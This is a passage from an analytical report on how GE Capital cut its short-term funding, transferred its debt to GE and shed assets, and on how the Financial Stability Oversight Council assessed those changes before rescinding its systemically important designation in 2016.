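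GE Capital's reliance on short-term funding fell sharply but did not end. The company expected to shed its last deposits when it sold its foreign banks, but it planned to keep about $5 billion of commercial paper. It would still have to find buyers for new notes as the old ones matured, though for a far smaller amount than in 2008.

### Repaying debt without replacing it

GE Capital usually repaid old notes with money from new ones. When it sold a business, it no longer had that business's loans to fund, so it could repay the notes with the buyer's cash and not borrow again.

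In the first quarter of 2016, when most of the Wells Fargo sale closed, GE Capital received $36.5 billion from selling businesses, according to GE. It used $14.0 billion to reduce its debt and $7.6 billion to pay dividends, nearly all of them to GE. It put $3.6 billion into bank deposits that would mature in July, and its cash rose by $5.7 billion. The rest went to other uses, including operating costs.

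GE had said in April 2015 that it did not expect GE Capital to issue more long-term debt for at least five years. Under the plan and the other disposals, GE Capital expected to reduce its total funding by about $260 billion from the $350 billion it had at the end of 2014. It expected about $230 billion of that reduction in the first three years.

GE Capital could sell assets much faster than its debts matured. If a company sold loans in 2015 that it had funded with a bond due in 2019, it would still owe interest on the bond until 2019. GE Capital could buy its bonds back early, but at a cost. In the first quarter of 2016, it repurchased $4.9 billion of long-term and subordinated debt and recorded a loss of $414 million, about 8% of the amount retired.

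GE Capital waited for most of its debt to mature. In the meantime, it accumulated cash and paid more interest than a company of its new size would normally need to. It expected its cash to return to a more normal level in 2019, so the growth in its liquid assets since 2012 was partly temporary. It assumed that the smaller company it expected to become would hold about $22 billion of cash.

The Council published two sets of figures for long-term debt. The debt fell 41%, from $269 billion to $159 billion, when debt due within a year is included, and 50%, from $225 billion to $113 billion, when it is excluded.

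For 2012 the two figures are consistent, since $269 billion less the $44 billion due within a year is $225 billion. For 2016 they differ by $3 billion, since $159 billion less $43 billion is $116 billion rather than $113 billion. The $159 billion comes from GE's accounts for March 31, 2016, while the $113 billion comes from the rescission request, which used the Federal Reserve's reporting rules and adjusted figures from the end of 2015.

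The second pair shows a larger percentage drop because the debt due within a year barely changed, from $44 billion to $43 billion. This was partly because GE Capital had brought some repayments forward through a debt exchange in late 2015. After the $43 billion, scheduled repayments fell to an average of about $15 billion a year through 2019. By comparison, $167 billion was due within five years at the end of 2012.

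Long-term debt fell in dollars but grew from 49% to 57% of GE Capital's assets, as one would expect from a move away from short-term funding. Long-term debt gives a company more time because its holders generally cannot demand repayment before the due date.

### How GE took responsibility for the debt

While GE Capital was repaying debt, GE agreed to pay if GE Capital could not. On April 10, 2015, the day it announced the sales, GE guaranteed about $210 billion of GE Capital's debt, according to its *Form 8-K* (2015), a filing that told investors about the plan. The guarantee covered principal and interest on all of GE Capital's tradable long-term debt securities and commercial paper.

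Before the guarantee, GE had supported GE Capital through the income maintenance agreement that it strengthened during the crisis. The agreement required GE to pay GE Capital in certain circumstances, which helped creditors indirectly by keeping GE Capital able to pay them. The guarantee gave creditors a direct claim on GE if GE Capital missed a payment.

GE Capital then completed the debt exchange in the last quarter of 2015. Investors swapped existing debt for $36 billion of new notes ($31 billion of principal and $5 billion of premium) from a GE Capital company outside the United States. The notes ran for six months, five years, ten years or twenty years, and GE guaranteed them too.

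GE Capital was separating its American and foreign businesses at the time and wanted each to have its own funding. The short notes suited foreign assets that it expected to sell soon. The notes that matured on April 15 made up $16.4 billion of the $43 billion that GE Capital had to repay within a year of March 2016.

When General Electric Capital Corporation merged into GE on December 2, 2015, GE assumed $92.6 billion of its debt, $87.7 billion in senior unsecured notes and $4.9 billion in commercial paper. GE did not need to assume the notes from the exchange, because the foreign company had issued them.

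The lending businesses went to the new holding company, so without a further agreement GE would have owed the debt while its subsidiary kept the assets the debt had funded. GE Capital therefore agreed to pay GE whatever GE needed to service the assumed debt. The balance GE Capital owed under this agreement fell to $84.7 billion by the end of 2015 and to about $74 billion by March 31, 2016.

Bondholders could now claim payment from GE, which could in turn claim the money from GE Capital. In normal times, the money still came from GE Capital's loans, leases and cash. If GE Capital ran short, GE would have to pay bondholders from its own resources.

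Of the $159 billion of long-term debt in GE Capital's accounts, it owed $74 billion to GE and about $85 billion to outside investors. GE in turn owed that $74 billion to outside investors, so the merger did not reduce the group's total debt.

At the end of March 2016, GE was directly liable for the $74 billion of finance debt it had assumed and guaranteed another $82 billion. Together, these amounts were roughly eight times GE's own industrial borrowing of about $19 billion.

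In its request to rescind the designation, GE argued that distress at GE Capital would not by itself cause losses to holders of the debt GE had guaranteed, so they would have much less reason to run. The argument is sound as long as GE can pay. The Council gave the guarantee considerable weight on that basis, although GE's own finances later came under strain.

### One credit line in place of many

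GE Capital also changed its backup credit lines. A committed credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount whenever the borrower asks. In June 2012, GE Capital had about $49 billion in committed lines from 54 financial institutions. By March 31, 2016, it had a single line of about $42 billion from GE. GE had lines from 44 institutions, and GE Capital had an unconditional right to use them.

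GE's list of risk measures shows this as a 98% drop, from 54 institutions to one. The banks' position changed much less. There were ten fewer of them, and they had promised about $7 billion less than in 2012. If GE Capital needed the full $42 billion, it would ask GE, and GE would ask the banks, which would have to provide it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council acknowledged that the banks remained indirectly exposed.

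The lenders would at least be lending to GE, which had industrial profits as well as a finance business. GE would also have some time to repay under most of the credit lines. About $24.5 billion came from agreements with more than a year to run, and the other $17.3 billion came from 364-day agreements. GE could extend its borrowing under nearly all of the 364-day agreements for two years past the original due date.

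But GE might need the same lines for itself. It funded industrial operations in the United States with its own commercial paper program. According to GE, this paper averaged $12.7 billion and peaked at $17.4 billion during the first quarter of 2016, but only $1.5 billion was outstanding on March 31. GE had by then repaid most of it with overseas cash, which US tax rules allowed it to borrow briefly without paying US tax.

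GE often had more than twice as much commercial paper outstanding as GE Capital, which the published quarter-end balance did not show. In a panic that affected both companies, GE might want to draw on the credit lines to repay its own paper just as GE Capital asked for the money.

### A run test

A simple calculation shows how much the changes improved GE Capital's ability to survive a loss of funding. Suppose that every short-term lender leaves and that nobody will refinance the long-term debt due over the next year. GE Capital has to repay all of it from its liquid assets. These are cash and holdings that it can quickly turn into cash, such as US Treasury securities. Its cover is:

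liquid assets ÷ (short-term funding + long-term debt due within a year)

| | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Long-term debt due within a year | $44 billion | $43 billion |
| Cover | 40% | 135% |

In 2012, GE Capital would have been $85 billion short. In 2016, it would have had $20 billion left over.

GE Capital's liquid assets covered more of its obligations in 2016 than in 2012, mostly because it owed less. Its 2012 liquid assets would have covered 100% of its 2016 obligations, while its 2016 liquid assets would have covered only 54% of its 2012 obligations. This is reassuring because GE Capital expected to run down its extra cash as its debts matured.

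The figures in the 2016 column are from slightly different dates. Liquid assets and short-term funding are for the end of 2015, adjusted for sales and other major actions through March 31, 2016, and for the Goldman Sachs transfer on April 18. The debt due within a year is the unadjusted amount on March 31. The mismatch is unlikely to change the result much, since GE Capital's cover would have been 115% even if it had owed another $10 billion.

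The choice of what to count as liquid matters more. Using the $105.8 billion of liquidity that GE reported at GE Capital on March 31 would raise cover to 186%. That total included $26.1 billion of cash in businesses that GE Capital was selling or leaving. Some of that cash was probably about to go to Goldman Sachs along with the deposits, so the lower figure is a better guide.

GE Capital would have objected to including long-term debt. It argued in its resolution plan that debt nearing its due date does not present a risk of "running", because holders cannot demand repayment early. When only short-term funding is counted, cover rises from 58% to 550%. The objection is correct about the first days of a panic, but over a year, a company that cannot borrow has to repay a maturing bond in cash just as it has to repay commercial paper. With bonds, GE Capital would have had more time to prepare,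 so it might have been able to sell assets for a fair price.

Of the $43 billion due within a year, GE Capital owed $17 billion to GE rather than to outside investors. As the parent company, GE could choose to wait for repayment, but it had to pay its own bondholders on schedule, so excluding the $17 billion from GE Capital's short-term debt would only move the shortage to GE.

The test excludes the credit lines. Adding them raises coverage to about 75% in 2012 and 209% in 2016, assuming that the banks would lend and that GE Capital would ask them to, even though asking would alarm its creditors. The test also excludes loan repayments that GE Capital would receive during the year. On March 31, 2016, customers of the businesses it was keeping had $12.3 billion of loans due within twelve months. GE Capital could have used those repayments to pay its debts if it stopped making new loans.

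Other omissions make the result look too good. It leaves out the unused credit that GE Capital's customers might draw on during a panic, and the collateral GE Capital might have to hand over on the derivatives it used to manage interest rate and currency risk. The face amount of these derivatives was $299 billion in 2016, almost the same as the $303 billion in 2012, so this part of the business had not shrunk with the rest. Face amounts do, however, greatly overstate what a company could lose on such contracts.

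GE and GE Capital together held $75 billion of cash on March 31, 2016, but $53 billion of it was outside the United States. GE told investors that bringing some of that money home would lead to additional taxes. A company facing default would presumably bring it home and pay the tax, leaving less for creditors.

Regulators used a more detailed test, the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a company's liquid assets with the cash it would expect to pay out, minus some of the cash it would receive, during 30 days of severe stress. From January 2016, the Federal Reserve required GE Capital to maintain a ratio of at least 90%, and at the end of that month its ratio was 251%. GE did not publish a comparable figure for 2012, so the ratio does not show how much GE Capital had improved.

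Both tests assume the company still has all its cash, but a company in material financial distress might already have spent much of it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council accepted that GE Capital's liquid assets could fall short in that situation. The $42 billion credit line from GE would help, but it was smaller than the $57 billion that GE Capital had to repay within a year.

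## How the Council assessed the changes before rescinding

By early 2016 GE Capital had shed half its assets and most of its short-term funding. The Council had to decide whether the remaining company could still damage the US financial system if it got into trouble. It decided unanimously that GE Capital no longer met the standard for designation. Most of its reasoning holds up, but it never explained how far a company's risk to the financial system must fall before it will rescind a designation.

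### From the first meetings to the vote

GE Capital started meeting with staff of the Council's member agencies in early 2015. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016), they discussed the company's plans and how far it could reduce the risks it posed. The meetings continued periodically, which gave GE repeated chances to learn the regulators' concerns.

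The formal review began on March 18, 2016, when the Council told GE Capital that it was conducting its third annual reevaluation. The two earlier reviews had left the designation in place. GE Capital requested rescission on March 31, the first designated company to do so, according to American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*. The insurer MetLife had sued instead, and a federal district court struck down its designation on March 30.

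Staff met GE Capital in April, and the company sent further information in May and June in response to their questions. The Council did not publish the questions or the answers. Staff also consulted the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the British regulator that supervised GE Capital's businesses outside the United States.

On June 21, staff presented their analysis to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. According to the minutes, they described five main changes: the sales, the exit from whole lines of business, the new funding model, the reorganization of GE Capital's legal entities, and GE's guarantee or assumption of its debt. Staff said that GE Capital had addressed many of the risks identified in 2013, and they recommended rescission. The minutes, which are a summary rather than a transcript, record questions from members but no objections.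 SEC chair Mary Jo White sat out the discussion, as she had in 2013.

The June 28 decision was unanimous, with one member recused. The Treasury did not name that member, but it was presumably Mary Jo White.

The Council gave GE Capital a detailed explanation of its decision and published a version without the confidential information. Many of the figures in the public version come from the summary that GE had released in March. Other figures, including the big banks' exposure to GE Capital, appear only in GE's summary. The Council could compare GE's figures with confidential data and with the company's reports to the Federal Reserve, but outsiders mostly have to trust GE's figures.

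### What the Council asked

The Financial Stability Oversight Council examined what had changed since 2013, at GE Capital or in its markets, that could affect its earlier conclusion, rather than reconsidering the whole case. It still assumed for its analysis that GE Capital was in material financial distress, so the company's larger cash reserves counted in its favor only if they would limit the harm to others in that situation.

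This approach made the 2013 findings the benchmark. It suited GE, which had not contested the designation and could point to large changes. A company that thought the Council had been wrong to designate it would benefit less from such a review, because it might have nothing to change.

The Council based its decision on changes at GE Capital, though it could also have given weight to improvements outside the company. In a footnote, it mentioned the SEC's reforms of money market funds, which were due to take effect in October 2016 and required certain funds for institutional investors to let their share price float. The case for rescission was stronger because it did not depend on these rules, which no crisis had tested.

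### Losses at lenders and trading partners

In 2013 the Council feared that a default on GE Capital's commercial paper would start a run on money market funds. By 2016 this had become very unlikely. By GE's count, the number of funds holding the paper had fallen from 51 to none, and GE Capital's share of the US market was below 0.1%. The Council concluded that GE Capital's distress could not cause any fund to break the buck. This was slightly overstated, since a fund could start buying the paper again, but with only $5 billion outstanding the danger was small.

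Large global banks' exposure to GE Capital also fell. GE reported that global systemically important banks, the roughly 30 banks whose failure international regulators fear most, had $19 billion at risk in GE Capital in 2012 and $5 billion in 2016. The Council did not give these totals, but said that the banks' holdings of commercial paper, long-term debt and securitization debt had declined.

Even the $19 billion averages only about $650 million per bank. A few banks may have held much more, but direct losses at the largest banks were probably never the main danger. The Council also worried about uncertainty. If investors can't tell who is about to lose money on GE Capital, they may pull back from many firms at once, including firms with no exposure. A smaller and less prominent GE Capital would cause less of this confusion, although nobody can measure how much less.

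The $5 billion also excludes the bank credit lines that GE Capital could still draw on through GE. The banks would lose money only if GE failed to repay them, but they would have to supply the cash during a panic, when they would most want to keep it. The Council recognized that drawing on these lines would help GE Capital avoid rushed asset sales but would shift some of the pressure to the banks.

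Securitization had created a less obvious exposure. Investors who bought notes backed by a pool of GE Capital's loans had a claim on the pool and not on GE Capital. But the Council had found in 2013 that a severe downgrade of GE Capital could lead to a downgrade of the securitization entity and a fall in the value of its assets, which could cause the investors losses. By 2016, GE Capital had nearly eliminated this exposure by cutting its securitized debt by 90%.

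This is the strongest part of the Council's case, because the 2013 finding relied on a chain of events that started with commercial paper. GE Capital had since eliminated most of that paper and, at least at the end of 2015, had no funding from money market funds.

### Forced sales of assets

The Council's other main concern in 2013 was that GE Capital might be forced to sell assets. By 2016 this was less likely, because its short-term funding had fallen from 18% of total assets to 5%, while its most liquid holdings had risen from 10% to 29%. It also had much less to sell, since its loans and leases had fallen by 74%.

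| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All loans and leases | $277 billion | $72 billion |
| Commercial and industrial loans | $101 billion | $35 billion |
| Loans secured by real estate | $72 billion | $17 billion |
| Loans to consumers | $72 billion | $4 billion |

GE also reported that its remaining $265 billion of total assets included $77 billion in cash and similar holdings and $36 billion in the old insurance business. Only about $50 billion of the other $153 billion was in the United States. GE expected total assets to fall to $199 billion by the end of 2016.

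The Council argued that GE Capital's portfolio had also become less like those of the largest US banks, so a forced sale would do less damage to the banks' holdings. As evidence, the Council cited the 74% fall in loans and leases in its summary, but that figure mainly measures size, since a company can sell three quarters of its loans and keep the same mix.

GE's figures only partly support the Council's claim. Loans and leases fell from half of GE Capital's total assets to 27%, and consumer loans fell from 26% to 6% of those loans and leases. But real estate loans stayed at about a quarter, and commercial and industrial loans, which big banks also make, rose from 36% to 49%. The businesses that GE Capital kept are better evidence. They were in aviation leasing, energy and healthcare, where the Council noted that large financial institutions were generally less concentrated.

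Fewer firms know how to value and manage specialized assets, so a seller in a hurry may have to accept a very low price. The Council accepted that rapid sales of the remaining loans and leases could still depress prices, but it thought the losses were less likely to fall on other large financial institutions.

GE Capital's holdings of securities rose from $54 billion to $60 billion because the company bought more US Treasury and agency securities. Its holdings of riskier bonds fell only slightly, from $24 billion to $23 billion for corporate bonds and other domestic debt securities, and from $9 billion to $8 billion for securities backed by commercial mortgages or other assets. The Council was not very concerned, because GE Capital's holdings had become smaller relative to the markets for these securities. Most of the corporate bonds and commercial mortgage securities also belonged to the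 old insurance business, which could not use them to meet GE Capital's other needs for cash.

### Lost services

The possible loss of GE Capital's services had been the least important of the Council's concerns, and the sales removed most of that concern. GE Capital no longer served any of its 57 million American consumers or the 201,000 small businesses in its retail programs. Its US commercial and industrial loans had fallen from $57 billion to $12 billion. GE did not publish a new figure for its commercial customers.

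Most of GE Capital's former customers could still borrow. Synchrony continued to issue the store cards, and Wells Fargo and other buyers had taken over much of the business lending. The Council asked only whether GE Capital's failure would leave borrowers without credit, and for most of them it no longer would. The review did not cover whether the new lenders were less dangerous.

### The risks the Council accepted

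The Council found that GE Capital's potential to harm US financial stability had fallen significantly, but it described several risks that remained. GE made the stronger claim that GE Capital did not pose "any conceivable threat" to that stability.

The Council considered GE Capital's complexity. GE Capital had reduced the number of its legal entities and put its American and foreign operations under separate holding companies, but some debts and shared services still connected the two sides. GE said the new structure would let the company be wound down quickly and in an orderly way. The Council thought this could still be difficult because GE Capital had entities in many countries. It rescinded the designation anyway because a disorderly bankruptcy could now harm others in fewer ways.

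GE Capital also remained one of the world's leading aircraft lessors. The Council acknowledged this but published no analysis of how the failure of that business would affect airlines. The risk was probably modest, because aircraft already on lease can keep flying under a new owner. Airlines waiting for new leases would have the most to lose.

The face amount of GE Capital's derivatives had hardly changed, at $299 billion compared with $303 billion in 2012. Because the rest of the company had shrunk, this amount rose from 55% of total assets to 113%. The Council left these figures out of its public explanation, but said that GE Capital was putting more of its derivatives through central clearing, in which a clearinghouse stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both. The Council thought this reduced the danger "to some extent". Even in 2013, it had considered GE Capital's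 derivatives a relatively low risk to its trading partners, so the small change in their amount was not a good reason to keep the designation.

The vote created another risk, because it ended the Federal Reserve's supervision of GE Capital. The company had stopped filing its own reports with the SEC in December 2015. After June 28, no US regulator supervised GE Capital as a whole. The Kansas Insurance Department still regulated its US insurance operations. Britain's PRA still applied capital and liquidity requirements to the holding company for its foreign businesses, but would do so only as long as GE Capital owned banks in Europe, which GE planned to sell.

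Congress had told the Council to consider how far other regulators already oversaw a company. On this factor alone, GE Capital was a stronger candidate for designation than in 2013. But it would have been perverse to keep the company under Federal Reserve supervision just because nobody else supervised it, when it had made itself much safer.

Ending supervision made it harder to notice if GE Capital became dangerous again. The Council could designate the company a second time, but someone would first have to see the problem. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the Council's committee on nonbank designations had not met once during a five-year audit period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not identified or selected any company for designation. A committee that does not meet offers little protection,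 although the Council's members and staff can monitor companies in other ways.

### How much the guarantee proved

The weakest part of the Council's reasoning is its treatment of GE's guarantee. The Council accepted that GE Capital's distress would generally not hurt holders of the guaranteed debt unless GE was in distress too. It added that GE Capital had become less likely to cause distress at GE, because it was a smaller part of the group and relied less on short-term funding.

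But GE and GE Capital would probably get into distress together. A healthy GE would normally step in well before GE Capital defaulted, so if GE Capital was about to default, the most likely explanation would be that GE could not afford to help.

Suppose GE Capital runs short of money in 100 crises. In 90 of them, GE is healthy and pays what its subsidiary owes, so creditors lose nothing. In the other 10, GE is in trouble too, and its guarantee is worth much less. Across all 100, the guarantee is very valuable. But if the Council assumes that GE Capital is about to default despite GE's support, it should look mainly at the 10 in which GE can't pay.

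The Council could reply that GE might keep paying GE Capital's creditors even if GE Capital were insolvent on its own, and that investors who expect GE to pay have less reason to run. Both points are fair, but they depend on investors continuing to trust GE.

The decision probably did not depend on the guarantee. The remaining commercial paper was too small to cause a run on money market funds, bondholders generally could not demand early repayment, and the largest global banks held little of the debt. If GE and GE Capital had failed together, investors would have suffered large losses, but a repeat of the 2008 panic would have been less likely. The Council could have strengthened its case by showing that it held even if the guarantee failed.

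### The dispute over missing thresholds

The Council compared GE Capital before and after the changes, but it published no thresholds for total assets, short-term funding or exposure to big banks, and it did not say how much weight it gave to each. Its standard was whether the company's distress could cause "significant damage" to the broader economy, but it never defined "significant damage".

GE Capital's history gives only a rough idea of how much it had to change to win rescission. At the end of 2014, it had about $500 billion of assets and at least $93 billion of short-term funding. Most of its sales came after the Council's second annual review, which left the designation in place. The Council rescinded the designation after assets had fallen to $265 billion and short-term funding to $14 billion. The threshold was presumably somewhere within that very wide range. No one outside the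 Council can tell whether GE Capital could have kept Synchrony and still won rescission, or whether it could have kept most of its loans if it had funded them with long-term debt.

The Council accepted some remaining risks when it rescinded the designation. A company evidently does not have to become simple, reduce its derivatives or give up every leading market position to have its designation rescinded, at least if it improves as much elsewhere as GE Capital did.

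The Council's process included annual reviews, meetings, a written request and a vote, but it had no published standard that would let a company predict the result. *Hotel California*, an infographic from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, was therefore only partly right that there was still "no clear process" for designating a company or ending its designation.

In May 2016, while the Council was reviewing GE Capital, its executive director, Patrick Pinschmidt, was questioned under oath about what counted as significant damage to the economy. He answered that "there are no bright-line thresholds" and that each voting member had to decide. *The Arbitrary and Inconsistent FSOC Nonbank Designation Process* (2017), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, includes the exchange. The staff asked the Council for internal guidance on how to evaluate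 companies, and the Council told them that none existed.

The House staff worked for a chairman who strongly opposed Dodd-Frank, and the committee had not officially adopted their report. But the staff could also cite two nonpartisan agencies that work for Congress. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that the Council had followed its procedures in its first three designations, including GE Capital's, but had not documented exactly how it decided that a company's characteristics were significant enough. The Congressional Research Service later examined the Council's evaluation memos. It found the individual decisions plausible, but it could not confirm that the Council was more likely to designate companies that posed a greater threat. It had the same difficulty with decisions to rescind.

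The judge in the MetLife case similarly criticized the Council for never projecting the losses from MetLife's failure. Three months later, the Council's public explanation for rescinding GE Capital's designation did not project losses either. In *Too Big for Administrative Law?*, the legal scholar Adam White (2016) attributed the difficulty to the law itself, which requires regulators to predict hypothetical worst cases. White thought that the Council had probably gone beyond what courts allow. A rescission carried less legal risk because a company is unlikely to sue over a decision it asked for, so courts were unlikely ever to test the Council's reasoning about when to end a designation.

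The Council defended its approach by saying that it analyzes each company separately to account for that company's particular risks and the factors that reduce them. GE Capital's case shows why this can be sensible. If the Council had promised to rescind the designation once commercial paper fell below a certain amount, it could have had to do so before the company had fixed the problem, because GE Capital at first replaced most of the paper it cut with deposits. Companies would also have a reason to stop cutting just below any limit, whatever risks they still posed.

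Under the Council's 2012 guidance, a company qualified for an initial review for designation if it had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. GE Capital was still far above both figures when the Council rescinded its designation. The Council could have set similar thresholds for companies seeking rescission. Meeting them would not have guaranteed rescission, but companies would have had a target.

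When the Council announced its decision, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said it showed that designation was "a two-way process". *FSOC’s De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), a statement from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the decision proof that the law was working as designed. GE Capital's case supports Lew's claim that a company can shed the designation, but it is much less helpful for judging how much a company must change to do so. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC* pointed out that GE Capital had essentially broken itself up, which made it a hard precedent to follow, and left open whether less drastic changes would have been enough.

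The lack of a published standard probably hurt GE less than it would hurt other companies. GE had more than a year of meetings in which to test its plans on the regulators' staff. At the June 21 meeting, Council members discussed the company's ability to understand why they had designated it. Other companies had very different businesses and could not learn what GE had learned in private. Such a company may sell more than it needs to, or decide that trying is too risky.

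In March 2026 the Council proposed guidance that would address part of the problem, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Council would tell a company or its regulators what they could do to avoid a designation and generally allow 180 days to do it. The company would then have a list of specific steps, while GE Capital had no such list in public. But this "off-ramp" comes before designation, so it would not provide steps for a company already under the stricter rules to leave them.

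The proposal would also change the test that the Council applied to GE Capital. The Council would designate a company only if its distress could cause "severe", rather than "significant", damage to the economy, and only if the expected benefits justified the costs. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, the Council would also consider how likely the company was to get into distress. It would then openly count a strong parent's guarantee as making failure less likely. As of July 15, 2026, the Council was still working on the final version.

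## Whether designation caused GE to shrink GE Capital

Treasury Secretary Lew and Better Markets both treated the 2016 rescission as evidence that designation works. That is true only if GE sold partly because of the designation. GE had been shrinking its finance business since 2008 and gave mostly commercial reasons for the 2015 plan. The cost of the designation matters because, if it was small, GE would have had little reason to sell $200 billion of its business to escape it.

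### What the designation cost GE

Designation left the Federal Reserve to set GE Capital's capital and liquidity requirements, which took two years. Until then, GE Capital had to accept examinations, write a resolution plan and get approval for certain acquisitions. The Federal Reserve proposed stricter rules in November 2014, received 21 comments, and adopted a final order with two phases in July 2015 (Federal Register, 2015).

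| | From January 1, 2016 | From January 1, 2018, if still designated |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer; a basic leverage ratio of 4% | A 4% enhanced leverage ratio, annual capital plans and stress tests |
| Liquidity | A liquidity coverage ratio of 90% in 2016 and 100% from 2017, calculated monthly | The same ratio calculated daily, and stricter management of liquidity risk |
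| Board | No new requirement | A majority of directors independent of management at GE and GE Capital, an independent chair, and a fully independent risk committee |
| Dealings with GE | No new requirement | Restrictions on transactions between GE Capital and its affiliates |

The enhanced leverage ratio compares a company's capital with its total assets plus commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet, such as unused credit lines. If GE Capital's ratio had fallen to 4% or below, it would have faced limits on its dividends to GE and on executives' bonuses. The Federal Reserve first proposed 5%, the standard for the largest American banks, but settled on 4% because GE Capital's failure would do less damage than theirs. For a company with $500 billion of assets and commitments, each percentage point equals $5 billion of capital.

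GE and its directors also objected to the proposed rules for GE Capital's board. The Federal Reserve wanted at least two GE Capital directors who did not sit on GE's board, so that somebody would concentrate on GE Capital's safety. GE's independent directors replied that these two would still owe a legal duty to GE, the only shareholder. They and GE Capital proposed that independent members of GE's board make up the majority of GE Capital's board. The Federal Reserve dropped the two-director requirement and required an independent majority.

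The 2016 requirements probably cost little to meet. According to the staff memo attached to *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards* (2015), GE Capital had "largely implemented" them six months before they took effect. The 2018 requirements would have cost more, but GE Capital never had to meet them. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who presented the order, explained in *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo* (2015) that the full standards would never take effect if the Council rescinded GE Capital's designation first. GE therefore had about two and a half years to get the designation rescinded.

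GE Capital's chief executive, Keith Sherin (2015), had asked for more in a letter to the Federal Reserve, requesting that it delay the whole order until January 2018 so that the company could concentrate on its asset sales. Tarullo answered that nobody could be sure when or whether GE would complete them.

The final order understates the regulatory burden GE expected when it decided to sell. When GE announced its plan in April 2015, it still faced the November 2014 proposal, which included the 5% ratio, the two outside directors, and several requirements due to start in July 2015. The Federal Reserve delayed the stricter rules largely because GE had announced the plan.

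The order also overstates what designation added. Until Synchrony separated from GE, the Federal Reserve would have supervised GE Capital even without the designation, because the company owned a savings bank. Designation therefore added less before the separation than after it.

Designation may even have had some value to GE Capital. State National Bank of Big Spring, a Texas bank, claimed in a lawsuit that the designation helped GE Capital compete, because lenders would take it as a sign that the government would not let the company fail. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 2015 for lack of standing. If lenders did expect the government to protect GE Capital, the company could borrow more cheaply while designated, and GE had less to gain from ending the designation.

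### The exit condition

A simple comparison, the exit condition, helps separate the designation from GE's other motives. Let S be the total cost of keeping the designation, in today's money, and p the chance that selling will end it. G is the value of every other gain from selling, such as a simpler company that investors value more highly. L is what the owner loses by selling, including taxes, fees, and any gap between the sale price and what the business was worth to the owner. The company sells if

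pS + G > L

The designation made the difference only if GE's other gains from selling were smaller than its losses from selling. Suppose a company would save $5 billion if regulators lifted its designation, has a 60% chance of that happening if it sells its assets, and would lose $10 billion by selling them. Its expected saving is $3 billion. If its other gains from selling are $8 billion, it sells, because the total of $11 billion exceeds the loss, and it would not have sold without the designation. If its other gains are $12 billion, it would have sold anyway. In both cases, outsiders see a designated company sell its assets and regulators release it.

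GE did not publish an estimate of how much it would save by losing the designation. The closest available figure is for the insurer AIG, whose designation the Council rescinded in 2017. Analysts expected AIG to save $100 million to $150 million a year in compliance costs, which both they and the company called modest. If GE Capital had expected to spend $150 million a year on compliance forever, the present value of that cost would be about $3 billion at a discount rate of 5%.

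That figure leaves out the cost of holding more capital. If the new rules had forced GE Capital to replace $5 billion of debt with shareholders' money, and shareholders expected a return five percentage points higher than lenders did, the extra cost would be $250 million a year, or another $5 billion in present value at the same discount rate. S would then be about $8 billion. This addition is speculative, since the rule would have cost nothing if GE Capital already held enough capital. On the other hand, the total excludes GE's loss of control over its subsidiary.

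L is also hard to estimate. GE expected $16 billion in charges, about $12 billion of which was non-cash. If GE's accounts had overstated the value of the assets, the sales did not cause that $12 billion loss. The remaining $4 billion may be closer to what selling cost GE. Escaping the designation could have justified the sales almost by itself if L was $4 billion, but if L was $16 billion, GE must have expected other large gains.

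### Evidence that GE sold to escape

GE openly wanted the designation to end. The summary at the top of its April 2015 announcement included a commitment to work with regulators to end it, and Sherin wrote in a letter the next month that GE Capital expected to apply for this in 2016. GE had evidently worked out which changes the Council would care about, because the letter set out GE Capital's targets alongside measures the Council had used in 2013, such as commercial paper, long-term debt and the number of American consumer accounts.

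The timing is also consistent with designation as a cause. The Federal Reserve spelled out the stricter rules in November 2014. GE Capital objected to parts of them in a February 2015 letter, when it was on course to shed only about $94 billion of assets, including Synchrony. It also met with regulators' staff early that year. It announced the much larger plan in April, within ten weeks of the letter, though GE had presumably been working on it for longer than that.

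Several legal scholars have used the case to argue that designation changes behavior by making risk expensive. In *Dodd-Frank Is a Pigouvian Regulation* (Yale Law Journal, 2018), Levine and Macey compared the costs of designation to a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm it imposes on others. A government can tax a polluter for each ton it emits and let the polluter decide how to cut back. Similarly, the Federal Reserve made a large, risky finance company more expensive to own but let GE choose which businesses to sell. Levine and Macey found a similar pattern at big banks, which sold commodities businesses as the rules for them became more costly.

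Comparing designation to a pollution tax captures GE's freedom to choose, but a pollution tax falls with every ton a company cuts, and the cost of designation did not fall as steadily. Capital requirements decline as a company shrinks, but much of the compliance work remains until the Council rescinds the designation. GE therefore had little regulatory reason to sell one business and a much stronger reason to complete a plan big enough to get the designation rescinded. That incentive fits what happened in 2015 better than a tax would, although a company leaving finance for commercial reasons might also have sold everything at once.

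According to Sherin's letter, GE Capital had been shrinking since 2008 and had made more than 40 divestitures by the end of 2014. Levine and Macey also date the start of this process too late, writing that the company began shedding certain assets shortly after its designation.

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, emphasized negotiation rather than cost. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The FSOC’s Off-Ramp for the Systemically Important Financial Firm*, he argued that the best number of new systemically important companies is zero. He said the Council should use the prospect of designation to bargain with companies until designation is unnecessary, much as the Justice Department negotiates changes to a merger before going to court. He saw the annual review as another chance to bargain with companies already designated. Gordon cited GE Capital as evidence, saying it had moved away from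 risky activities in response to the Council's guidance.

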